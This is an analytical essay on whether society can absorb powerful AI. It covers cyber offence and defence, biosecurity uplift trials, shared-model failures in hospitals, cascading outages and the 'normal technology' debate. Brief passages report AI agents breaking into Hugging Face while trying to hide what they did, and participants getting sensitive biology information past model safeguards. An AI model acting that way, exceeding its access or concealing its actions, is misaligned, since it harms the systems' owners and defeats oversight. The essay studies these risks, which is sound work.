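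For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale that no unaided person could match, and anyone could download them free. Attackers had them too, but defenders benefited most because they had deeper access to their own systems and people working on defence funded much of the tools' development. Kapoor and Narayanan say that the internet became safer through measures like these, along with rewards for reporting flaws, better browsers and better patching, without anyone having to restrict access to computers.

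Fuzzing is a good precedent for AI that finds flaws but a weaker one for AI that exploits them. A fuzzer detects that a program crashed, but turning the crash into an attack has usually taken a skilled person. Mythos Preview could also write the exploit, and it found a flaw in FFmpeg that automated tests had missed. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that language models are a real improvement but stress that they build on tools that were already far beyond human ability. Those tools were far beyond human ability in the number of flaws they found, but if an attacker no longer needs a skilled person to write the exploit, many more people can attack.

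Kapoor and Narayanan also concede that attackers briefly had an overwhelming advantage when malicious programs first spread by themselves across the internet, and that 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping and search sites. They think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. They expect that AI might upset the balance again, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk because many are poorly defended. They favor spending more on protecting these targets instead of relying on restrictions on models.

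Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, use "trailing-edge" for organisations that depend on old software and have too few security staff. They think most companies are closer to this description than to the well-equipped firms in optimistic forecasts. A large software company can have an AI check every line of code before it ships, but a rural hospital may have nobody to run the AI, and the firm that wrote its software may have closed. The hospital still benefits when its remaining suppliers use AI to fix their products, but it also faces every attacker who becomes capable because of AI. VulnCheck's finding that AI had so far helped defenders more than attackers could therefore be right overall but wrong for small hospitals.

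### Why biology is different

The hopeful part of Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument depends on defenders finding and closing nearly every weakness, which nobody can do for the human body.

| What moves the balance | Software | Infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds a weakness first | Both sides can search for unknown flaws | Scientists already know of many diseases to which most people have no immunity |
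| Cost of a repair | Often a few lines of code | A vaccine or drug, with trials and factories |
| Speed of a repair | Minutes to months | Usually months or years, one person at a time |
| Harm from one success | Usually limited to systems with the flaw | Could spread from person to person around the world |

Some defences work against many diseases at once, which partly makes up for this. Bengio and colleagues mention reducing the spread of disease indoors, drugs that work against a wide range of viruses, and better surveillance to detect outbreaks early. AI could also speed up vaccine and drug development. But these measures take years to put in place, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out.

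### Whether AI helps beginners

Because repair is so slow, it matters greatly how many people could carry out a biological attack. Early studies found that AI made little difference. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, describes an OpenAI test with 100 participants in which GPT-4 improved accuracy at most slightly over the internet alone. The research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without AI.

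Models then became much better at answering biology questions. According to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, later tested a pre-release model that outperformed all the experts.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested whether large language models help people who know little biology. They gave computer-based problems to 57 novices, 10 from fields such as English and philosophy and 47 with a scientific or technical background. The novices had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had no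 AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so they might have done better with more time. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the non-profit Active Site, the most informative test of whether AI helps people do laboratory work rather than just answer questions. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with very little laboratory experience attended four-hour sessions for eight weeks. They attempted tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in. Half could use leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the other half had only the internet. Participants received safety training but no other laboratory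 instruction.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and generally got further before failing. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (less likely to succeed with AI) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

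This surprised people who had studied the subject. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results. Hong and colleagues report forecast success rates of 27 per cent with AI and 12 per cent without it. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, wrote for METR that several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat afterwards.

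So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial is fairly good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn beginners into competent virologists, but poor evidence that they gave no help.

It is also unclear why AI helped so little. One popular explanation was that beginners lacked hands-on skill, which a chatbot could not give them. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, checked this by reading participants' notebooks and AI conversations for one of the tasks. Participants had to choose materials and a method before starting the practical work. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but only 12 of them succeeded, which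 made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

But many of the 56 had asked for several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given bad advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. Still, the 29 may have been more careful or more able than the rest, so better advice would not necessarily bring everyone up to 41 per cent. This was also just one task, which the organisers had simplified.

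In a larger study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with little scientific training to plan attacks that would cause at least 100 casualties. Some had an AI model and others only a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing which was which. The plans written with AI sometimes contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement only for radiological weapons, not for biological, chemical or nuclear ones. The results probably differ from Zhang and colleagues' because of the tasks, since a plan can contain many correct answers and still fail because of one bad step.

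The Active Site trial and the studies by Zhang, Gupta and their colleagues all tested novices. Bengio and colleagues note an ongoing debate over whether AI mainly helps novices or people who already have expertise. Trained scientists can recognise bad advice and already have practical skills, so AI might make them dangerous sooner. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) covers five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for worrying biological research. Anthropic could see and block them only because it hosts the model. We cannot tell from five cases how common such use is, or whether anyone intended harm.

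### Materials, equipment and hands-on skill

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that, besides information, an attacker needs materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how. Governments can make some of these harder to get whether or not AI improves, for example by requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders.

The Active Site trial mostly supports this argument. The organisers provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and participants had about 156 hours to practise, yet only about one in 17 finished the core tasks. A real attacker would also have to obtain the equipment and materials without attracting attention. But attackers could take longer than the trial's eight weeks, work in a team or recruit someone with a biology degree.

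Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that people exaggerate the obstacle by treating all laboratory skills as equally hard to learn. They estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, but that learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They think the simplest kinds of biological misuse require only the basic skills, which are common. About 7,500 students a year, some still at school, take part in iGEM, a competition to engineer living things.

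The trial partly supports them. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. But hardly anyone completed the whole sequence, so a beginner who can learn each skill separately may still be unable to combine them.

Of the obstacles attackers face, bad advice from AI is diminishing fastest. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* describes evidence that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. This does not show that a beginner could follow the guidance successfully, and no published trial has repeated the Active Site experiment with the models of late 2026.

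Four leading models came out while that trial was running, so its results were dated by the time it ended. Righetti suggests running such trials about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial found that a model helped beginners a great deal, its developer could then strengthen the safeguards. Righetti acknowledges that this works only for releases a developer can reverse, so the result would come too late for a model with public weights.

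## Does dependence on AI make essential services more fragile?

A hospital can lose its computers without anyone attacking it. On 19 July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers running its Falcon software. CrowdStrike could not repair them over the internet, so somebody had to fix each one in person. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, some ports and factories closed briefly, and hospitals called off non-urgent operations.

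*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals, or 34 per cent. The failed services included patient records, medical scans and fetal monitors. The research team, based in San Diego, was already scanning hospitals' internet services for signs of ransomware, so it recorded the disruptions as they happened. One of its two methods detected 128 failures on 19 July, compared with about six a day over the previous fortnight. The other detected disruptions at 553 of the hospitals, of which 321 recovered within six hours and 43 took more than 48. Scanning internet services from outside cannot show whether any patient was harmed.

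This was a common-mode failure. Hospitals with different owners, buildings and staff failed together because they ran the same program. A general AI could become a more widely shared component, since one model can write a hospital's notes, answer a bank's customers and plan a water company's repairs.

### A hundred hospitals and one model

If 100 hospitals each used an AI system to manage beds and drug orders, and each system failed independently on 1 per cent of days, the number of systems failing on a given day would follow a binomial distribution. The chance of ten or more failing on the same day would be the sum of C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ for k from 10 to 100. This is about 0.000000076, or one day in roughly 36,000 years on average.

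Now suppose all 100 hospitals use the same model, which also fails on 1 per cent of days. They all lose it at once three or four times a year. The average loss is still one hospital per day, so an inspector who looked only at averages would see no difference.

The difference matters because hospitals help each other. If the region can send patients elsewhere when up to nine hospitals are in trouble, independent failures will almost never exceed that limit. But when a shared model fails, 91 hospitals are left without help. This makes the region fragile in the same way as the hospital with 48 hours of fuel.

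There are also arrangements between these extremes. The table adds one in which ten independent models serve ten hospitals each.

| Arrangement | Ten or more hospitals fail | Twenty or more fail | All 100 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate system for each hospital | One day in 13 million | Practically never | Practically never |
| Ten models, ten hospitals each | About one day in 10 | One day in 234 | Practically never |
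| One model for all | One day in 100 | One day in 100 | One day in 100 |

With ten models instead of one, failures are more frequent because any of the ten could fail, but each usually affects only ten hospitals, and the region almost never loses them all. Whether this is better depends on how well the region can cope with losing ten hospitals at once.

Downtime of 1 per cent is a pessimistic figure for today's services. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?*, a page that tracks users' complaints, listed 22 incidents in the year to 3 September 2026. They totalled about 22 and a half hours, or roughly a quarter of 1 per cent of the year. The average incident lasted about an hour, and most hospitals could probably manage without the service for that long.

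A defect in a shared model can be harder to notice than an outage. If an update made the model misread one kind of scan, all 100 hospitals would start making the same mistake, and a doctor who asked another hospital for a second opinion might get the same wrong answer. Open weights would let hospitals run their own copies, so they would not all go offline when one company's servers failed, but the copies would still share the defect.

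### Backups that share a supplier

A second AI service from a different company might not have helped a hospital on 3 September 2026, when outages at ChatGPT, Claude and Grok overlapped. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI fixed a routing error in about 34 minutes, though ChatGPT had further trouble later. Anthropic's problems ended by 9:16 that morning, Pacific time, and some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) put American complaints about ChatGPT alone at over 35,000.

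SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, confirmed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Nobody has publicly confirmed that the three failures had a common cause, and OpenAI's explanation suggests that at least part of its trouble had a separate cause. But rival companies do share buildings. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, had reported in June that Anthropic was paying $1.25 billion a month to use a SpaceX data centre. A hospital that bought both Claude and Grok to be safe could therefore still depend on the same data-centre owner for both.

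Carmakers similarly discovered in 2011 that their various suppliers of metallic paint all got their pigment from one factory, which had closed after the Japanese tsunami. David Manheim uses this case in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* to show how companies that have tried to spread their risks can still share a weak point. He also mentions Spectre, a family of flaws that affected processors across the industry because their designers had all used the same technique to make them faster. Models from different developers might likewise share a weakness if the developers train them in similar ways.

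The US government's order against Fable 5 kept that model from the public for 19 days, much longer than any of the outages on 3 September lasted. Engineers usually want to restore a service as fast as they can, but a government that has withdrawn a model for safety reasons may not want to restore it quickly.

### Cascades between services

Failures can also cascade, with one causing the next. Manheim starts with a simple case in which a service stops if any of the services it needs stops. If each needed service i fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance of a stoppage is 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − Fₙ), which is a little less than the sum of the separate chances.

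Suppose a ward needs electricity, water, a network connection and patient records, and each is missing on 1 per cent of days. The ward lacks at least one of them on 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, of days. If it also starts to depend on an AI model that fails equally often, the figure rises to 4.9 per cent. But if the AI halves the failure rate of the other four, perhaps by predicting which parts will break, the figure falls to 3.0 per cent. Depending on AI can therefore make the ward safer, as long as the AI prevents more failures than it causes.

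On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and set off a small cascade of failures involving AI. Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that 130,000 customers had no electricity at one point, and that Waymo's driverless taxis were stopping in the middle of the street.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The power cut turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask for confirmation before crossing. They got through more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the jams. The power cut had also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and robotaxis can be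 a hazard when they lose contact with the people who assist them remotely. Waymo paused the service while the city tried to keep the streets clear for emergency vehicles, and resumed it the next day, according to Ars Technica's *Power outage paralyzes Waymo robotaxis when traffic lights go out*.

Waymo says the confirmation requests had worked well in smaller power cuts, but as with the hospital's fuel, coping with small cuts did not reveal the limit. If remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute, 50 a minute cause no lasting delay, but at 90 a minute the queue grows by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, a car that asks for help has to wait ten minutes.

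Sharma and Pursiainen argue in *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (2026) that AI designed for statistically predictable uncertainty performs poorly in cascading failures that go beyond its training. They recommend limiting how much it may do on its own. The San Francisco case complicates that advice, because the cars' requests for human help were part of the reason they got stuck. Waymo responded by giving the cars more information about power cuts so that they could more decisively cross junctions where the traffic lights were out. Human approval makes an AI system safer only if enough people are available to give it during a crisis, when many requests arrive at once.

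The episode did limited damage. The taxis did not cause the power cut, and the traffic would have been bad without them. Axios points out that hundreds of frozen robotaxis would be a more serious problem after an earthquake or during a fire. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want anyone who puts AI into important services to check beforehand how failures could spread between the AI and the systems around it. They expect occasional malfunctions even if researchers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend.

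### Losing the human fallback

When a hospital's computers fail, its staff go back to paper and telephones. This works only while enough of them know how. If an AI system draws up drug orders well, experienced nurses get less practice at it and new ones may never learn. Managers then have good reason to employ fewer people and stop printing paper forms. The hospital runs well until the AI fails, and then the remaining staff have to do unfamiliar work in a hurry.

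A more reliable AI can do more harm when it fails, because staff get less practice at working without it. Suppose a hospital's AI system is down for ten days a year, and staff get enough practice to do 90 per cent of the work by hand. The hospital loses the equivalent of one day's work. A better system is down for only two days, but the staff are so out of practice that they can do just 30 per cent of the work. The hospital now loses 1.4 days' work, all within two days. Regular drills would fix this, but they take time and seem pointless in a year without failures.

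Even before AI, many hospitals were badly prepared for computer failures. Tully and colleagues cite research showing that hospitals often neglect their backup procedures, and that medical errors are more common when staff use them. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike crash, reports that hospitals rely on these procedures for an average of more than 24 days after a successful cyberattack, at a cost of about $10 million. Even staff who remember the old routine may not be able to keep it up for that long.

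Some hospital managers already worry about this. *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026) reported a warning from a leader at the American hospital group Banner Health that AI may be quietly eroding clinical skills. Banner examines every AI tool before trainees may use it. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) described hospitals adding safeguards to protect doctors' skills and independent judgement. These reports show that managers take the danger seriously, but they don't measure how much skill anyone has lost.

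Staff also need permission to take over from AI. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) follows Susan, a fictional nurse based on the experiences of real ones. She had asked not to work that night's shift, but all week she could not find anyone on the staff who could override the scheduling system. A composite character cannot show how common such problems are. Still, even if nurses could easily draw up a rota by hand, a hospital has no real fallback if nobody can make the software accept it.

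### AI and the services it runs on

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) describe a two-way dependence between AI and essential services in *Load-Bearing*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They write that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. AI in turn needs data centres, which need electricity and water, and it needs telecommunications to carry its answers.

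Dependence on AI could make recovery slower. For example, a storm could bring down power lines and leave a data centre without power once its backup fuel runs out. If the electricity company used a model in that data centre to decide which lines to repair first, its engineers would work more slowly without it, and both the data centre and the model would stay offline for longer.

In the worst case, two systems depend on each other and neither can restart alone. *Systemic Fragility as a Vulnerable World* (Manheim, 2018) gives a hypothetical example from computer networks. One protocol finds routes for data and another transmits it, and over the years each comes to rely on the other. The network was originally built with older versions that did not have this problem. If the network shuts down completely, engineers need those older versions to restart it, but they can't use the network to send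 them. They could send them by post, but only if the postal service can operate without the network.

Data centres are also physical targets. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that these sites may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm a rival. An attacker gains more by destroying a data centre when more services rely on it.

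Companies can break the loop by ordinary means, but somebody has to notice it first. A company can run a model in several regions so that one storm does not stop it, and an electricity company can keep a printed plan or a small model on its own computers. These measures cost little compared with a long blackout.

### How deep the dependence goes

Pendleton and colleagues think AI is being adopted in American infrastructure faster than people can protect against its risks. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and exposed themselves to cyberattacks they still struggle with. They also expect AI to displace workers gradually, which would leave fewer chances for people to step in. They want their remedies adopted now, before reversing course becomes too difficult and expensive.

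The consequences of a failure depend on what the AI does. Pendleton and colleagues contrast a bank, where a faulty model might send a customer an unnecessary fraud alert, with an electricity or water company, where a faulty control system might cut off the supply. Uses also differ greatly within one company. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* describes a range from dashboards that help staff interpret data to systems that manage electrical load in real time. Operators still have their old instruments if a dashboard fails, but they may have only seconds to take over if a load-management system does.

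Widespread use is a poor measure of dependence. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which 81 per cent of doctors used AI, but a doctor who uses it to write up notes can type them instead. The outages of September 2026 are mildly reassuring. Three of the best-known AI services failed on one working morning, and the harm Xinhua described was a few hours of lost access for some users. That suggests most people could still manage without them, at least briefly. The outages are weak evidence of how people would cope with a week-long failure, or with any failure in 2030.

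AI can also prevent failures. CSET notes that it may give infrastructure companies more capable systems and better tools for detecting cyberattacks. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, expects AI agents to give small organisations round-the-clock security staff that they could never otherwise afford. His July 2026 essay on Windows on Theory, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, also suggests that if many different systems relied on a common layer of AI, protecting them all might partly be a matter of securing and updating that layer.

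The maker of a shared AI system can update its protections everywhere at once, which is an advantage over giving every hospital its own system. A small hospital would probably maintain its own AI badly. But CrowdStrike could also update its Falcon security software everywhere at once, and this is how one mistake reached millions of computers. Suppose 100 hospitals replace separate systems, which each fail on one day in 100, with a shared model that fails on one day in 1,000. The average number of failures falls by nine-tenths, but all 100 hospitals lose their AI on the same day about once every three years.

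A developer can reduce that danger by sending each update to a few customers first, and hospitals can reduce it by practising without the AI. Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete* calls for stress tests of the infrastructure behind AI, so that a failure in one component does not bring down everything else. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its *Fragile Foundations Sprint*, a project on services that keep people alive, expects that solutions will often come from outside computer security. For instance, a hand-operated valve on a water main works whatever happens to the software.

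### The fragile world hypothesis

Manheim thinks that mechanisms like these could eventually bring down civilisation. His fragile world hypothesis holds that if technological development continues indefinitely, fragility will grow until a shock big enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain. Fragility grows as useful inventions accumulate, because each one makes life more efficient but also adds something that can fail. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, by contrast, is mostly about single inventions that cause a catastrophe.

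He illustrates this with farming. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals. If it lost one of these, it could borrow from its neighbours. A modern farm needs satellites, computer chips, an internet connection and remote servers. If the servers go down, a dairy farmer may not know what feed is in stock or how much to order.

Manheim doubts that people could go back to something simpler once they noticed the danger, because by then they will have scrapped the old equipment, and the workers who understood it will have retired. He also expects companies to spend too little on resilience. A company that fails can lose only what it has, even if its failure ruins thousands of others, so it has no financial reason to guard against the rest of the damage. The moderate amount that companies do spend makes failures rare, which lets systems grow more complicated before anything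 exposes their weaknesses.

Manheim says the hypothesis would be wrong if any of its several assumptions failed. One assumption is that fragility stays hard to find, but AI may be changing that. Mythos Preview found software flaws that people had missed for decades, and similar systems might find weak points in a supply chain, such as the pigment factories. Companies would still have to fix what the AI found, and the backlog of unpatched software flaws shows how slow that can be.

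Manheim also gives too little weight to how connections help. Farmers once did not need satellites, but a local drought could ruin a farmer along with all the neighbours he might have borrowed from. A modern farmer can buy feed from another continent. Long supply chains spread both failures and help, and it is not obvious which effect is growing faster. The word "indefinitely" also weakens the hypothesis, because a collapse in 50 years and one in 50,000 would both fit it. The hypothesis is a good reason to look for hidden dependencies before a general AI adds more of them, but a developer cannot use it to judge how dangerous a particular release would be.

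### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that a different kind of dependence on AI could harm people even if nothing breaks. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need people as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI could do nearly all of that work, institutions would have less reason to look after people's interests, even if no AI ever disobeyed an order.

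Competition would drive the process. A company that kept people in charge of its decisions would lose business to a faster rival that did not, and a government might fear falling behind other governments. The changes would also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer needed workers could use their profits to influence laws. By the time people objected, they might lack the bargaining power to take back control, and they might no longer know how to run their own society, like hospital staff who have forgotten how to work on paper.

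Voting is an obvious check on this. Barak does not believe that a democracy would tolerate a permanent underclass, because widespread economic pain would force the government to respond, and American voters in both parties already distrust AI. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom no longer work. But pensioners are in a stronger position than people whom the economy would never need again, because they can vote and working people expect to need pensions themselves one day.

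Kulveit's side would reply that a government that runs on AI also needs its voters less. Barak shares this worry, and points out that AI officials would not leak documents or resign if a government told them to pursue its opponents. How strong the objection is therefore depends on a country's elections and courts. There is little evidence either way, because no society has come close to running without human work. Stix and colleagues left disempowerment out of their comparison of ways to lose control of AI because it was too uncertain.

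### Barak's "hot mess"

Barak guesses that if the arrival of AGI goes badly, no single cause will be to blame. He expects a "hot mess", in which many problems, none catastrophic alone, combine into a disaster. He compares it to the First World War, which none of the countries involved had intended to become a four-year global conflict.

He sketches one way it could happen. People blame AI for heavy job losses, and the backlash slows the building of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies keep it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and stops the general release of new models. From then on, only the developers and the security services use the best AI. Rumours spread about what it can do, and China begins its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a brief advantage and strikes first.

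One objection is that a story with this many steps is unlikely to come true. If it has seven steps and each has a 70 per cent chance of following from the one before, the chance that all seven happen is about 8 per cent. Barak can fairly answer that this is only a rough outline of one path, and that many others lead to a similar place. But this answer makes the idea hard to test, because almost any disaster with several causes would count as a hot mess.

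The comparison with 1914 also leaves out the crises that people defused. In 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union had many reasons to fear each other, but they still resolved the Cuban missile crisis. Governments would also have chances to interrupt Barak's sequence, for example by supporting laid-off workers before the backlash begins. Barak recommends this himself, and he thinks things will more likely than not turn out well.

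## How strong is the case that society can absorb powerful AI?

Barak is hopeful but gives few reasons why society would cope. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who doubt that AGI will be a milestone, give many more in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep control of and expect it to change society through the same slow process as earlier inventions. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

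The essay presents this as the median outcome but does not give its probability. It also leaves out military AI, so it offers no reassurance about armies racing to deploy AI.

### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an advance in AI has to pass through several stages before it affects many people, and that each stage limits how fast this can happen.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
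|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers invent more capable models | Computing costs, and a tendency to crowd around fashionable ideas |
| Applications | Companies turn models into products that do a particular job | Costly mistakes, and workplace knowledge that nobody has written down |
| Adoption | People and organisations start using the products and reorganise around them | Habits, training, caution, regulation and old ways of working |

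AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software allowed more driving, which produced better data. But that took over two decades, because a car's mistakes can kill people, so developers could only expand their tests gradually.

Hospitals also have good reason to be cautious. Epic, a medical records software company, developed a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool did well in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One clue it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the problem.

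Electricity shows how long the last stage can take. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity's effect on productivity was barely visible. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

A better model speeds up only the first stage. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, therefore said that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis. Their position is consistent, but it means that test scores can hardly count as evidence against the thesis. It has to be judged by how people use AI and what harm follows.

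### How a slow process could prevent disaster

If harm comes from use, people have many chances to intervene after a model is invented and before it causes a disaster. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible. If it steals them, its makers will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. They expect companies to give AI important work only after it has done well at less important work.

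They think companies often have a financial reason to be careful. Among developers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo became the market leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They accept that this incentive did not work for social media, because social harms are much harder to trace to a company's product than crashes are to a car. Misuse of a general AI would often be more like the social media case, because a hospital hacked by criminals may never learn which model they used.

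To stop misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor would strengthen defences outside the model rather than rely on its refusals. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the user is a marketer or a criminal planning to steal passwords, but spam filters, browsers that block malicious sites, and staff training can still stop the attack after the email is sent. This partly answers Aguirre's worry that people will strip the safeguards from any widely available AGI, because a spam filter works just as well on email from a model without safeguards. It is less reassuring where the later defences are weak or slow, as they are against a new disease.

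People also have to stay in control of the systems they use. The essay recommends giving each system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, and building in automatic cut-offs like those stock exchanges introduced after the "flash crash" of 2010. Narayanan and Kapoor think these measures will be enough because they don't believe AI is, in any useful sense, more intelligent than people assisted by AI.

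*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) disputes the claim that people with AI will always keep up with AI alone, using chess as a counterexample. After losing to a computer, world champion Garry Kasparov promoted contests in which a person and a computer played as a team. These teams at first kept up with computers playing alone, but by about 2013 the person was adding nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because speed matters unusually much in it. The paper replies that AI also far outperformed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, where speed was not what limited them. The claim therefore requires a separate prediction for each kind of work.

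Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They think events such as elections depend partly on chance, and that a good team of forecasters already comes close to the best anyone can do. The critique's objection is that people's understanding is too limited for them to tell how much of what happens is really due to chance.

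### What they changed in 2026

In September 2026, after AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) reassessed their earlier claims in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They concluded that they had paid too little attention to accidents during development and testing, before a model is released, and had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking, because they had given too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

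They believe other parts of their view have held up. The agents' behaviour became widely known while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they did, as one would expect if danger grows gradually and people get warnings. That is fair, but a warning helps only if people act on it, and the errors they admit to are about whether people do.

Two months later, Kapoor and colleagues restated the view when they announced a new research organisation, STABL. They called advanced AI a transformative technology and said that institutions need serious reform to keep serving their purpose. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues want to know whether trials could safely become faster, whereas many people only point to the delay, either to dismiss the promised cures or to defend the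 existing rules.

The original essay compared AI to electricity, so calling it transformative is not a reversal. But the emphasis on reform makes the claim more conditional. In this version, society can absorb powerful AI if it changes a good deal. Kapoor and colleagues want society's defences to centre on resilience, which they describe as the most neglected part.

### How far AI has spread

The original essay cited an August 2024 survey in which 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, which produces text or images. Most used it so little that it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

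The same survey suggested that generative AI had spread faster than the personal computer. It reached 40 per cent of adults within two years of its first mass-market product, while personal computers reached 20 per cent within three years. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that this comparison ignores how many hours people spent on each and how much more a computer cost.

Such light use fits the normal technology view, though a 2024 survey cannot measure how much people rely on the far stronger models of 2026. A society that adopts AI this slowly also has more time to notice problems before it depends on AI completely.

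Critics think averages like these are the wrong measure. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the essay by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts rapid AI progress, argues that the most aggressive adopters will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but in one study 76 per cent of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. In another study, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

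The group also points out that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. A government official could affect the whole economy by asking a chatbot for a tariff policy in one sitting. In the group's forecasts, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. If AI companies automate their own research, slow adoption by ordinary businesses, such as furniture shops, makes little difference.

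*AI is Not Normal Technology* grants that adoption may be slow but argues that this reflects institutions rather than AI itself. It would compare AI with social media and smartphones, which spread within years rather than decades. It also doubts that AI is comparable to electricity at all, because earlier technologies helped people think, while AI can do some of the thinking for them. Nobody can know in advance which comparison is right. Still, institutions matter to whether society can absorb a release, because they would have to absorb it.

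Slow adoption also has a drawback for safety. While it delays a hospital's dependence on AI, it equally delays the hospital's use of AI to find and fix its own weaknesses.

### Young people's jobs

People have most often predicted a sudden shock in employment. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent.

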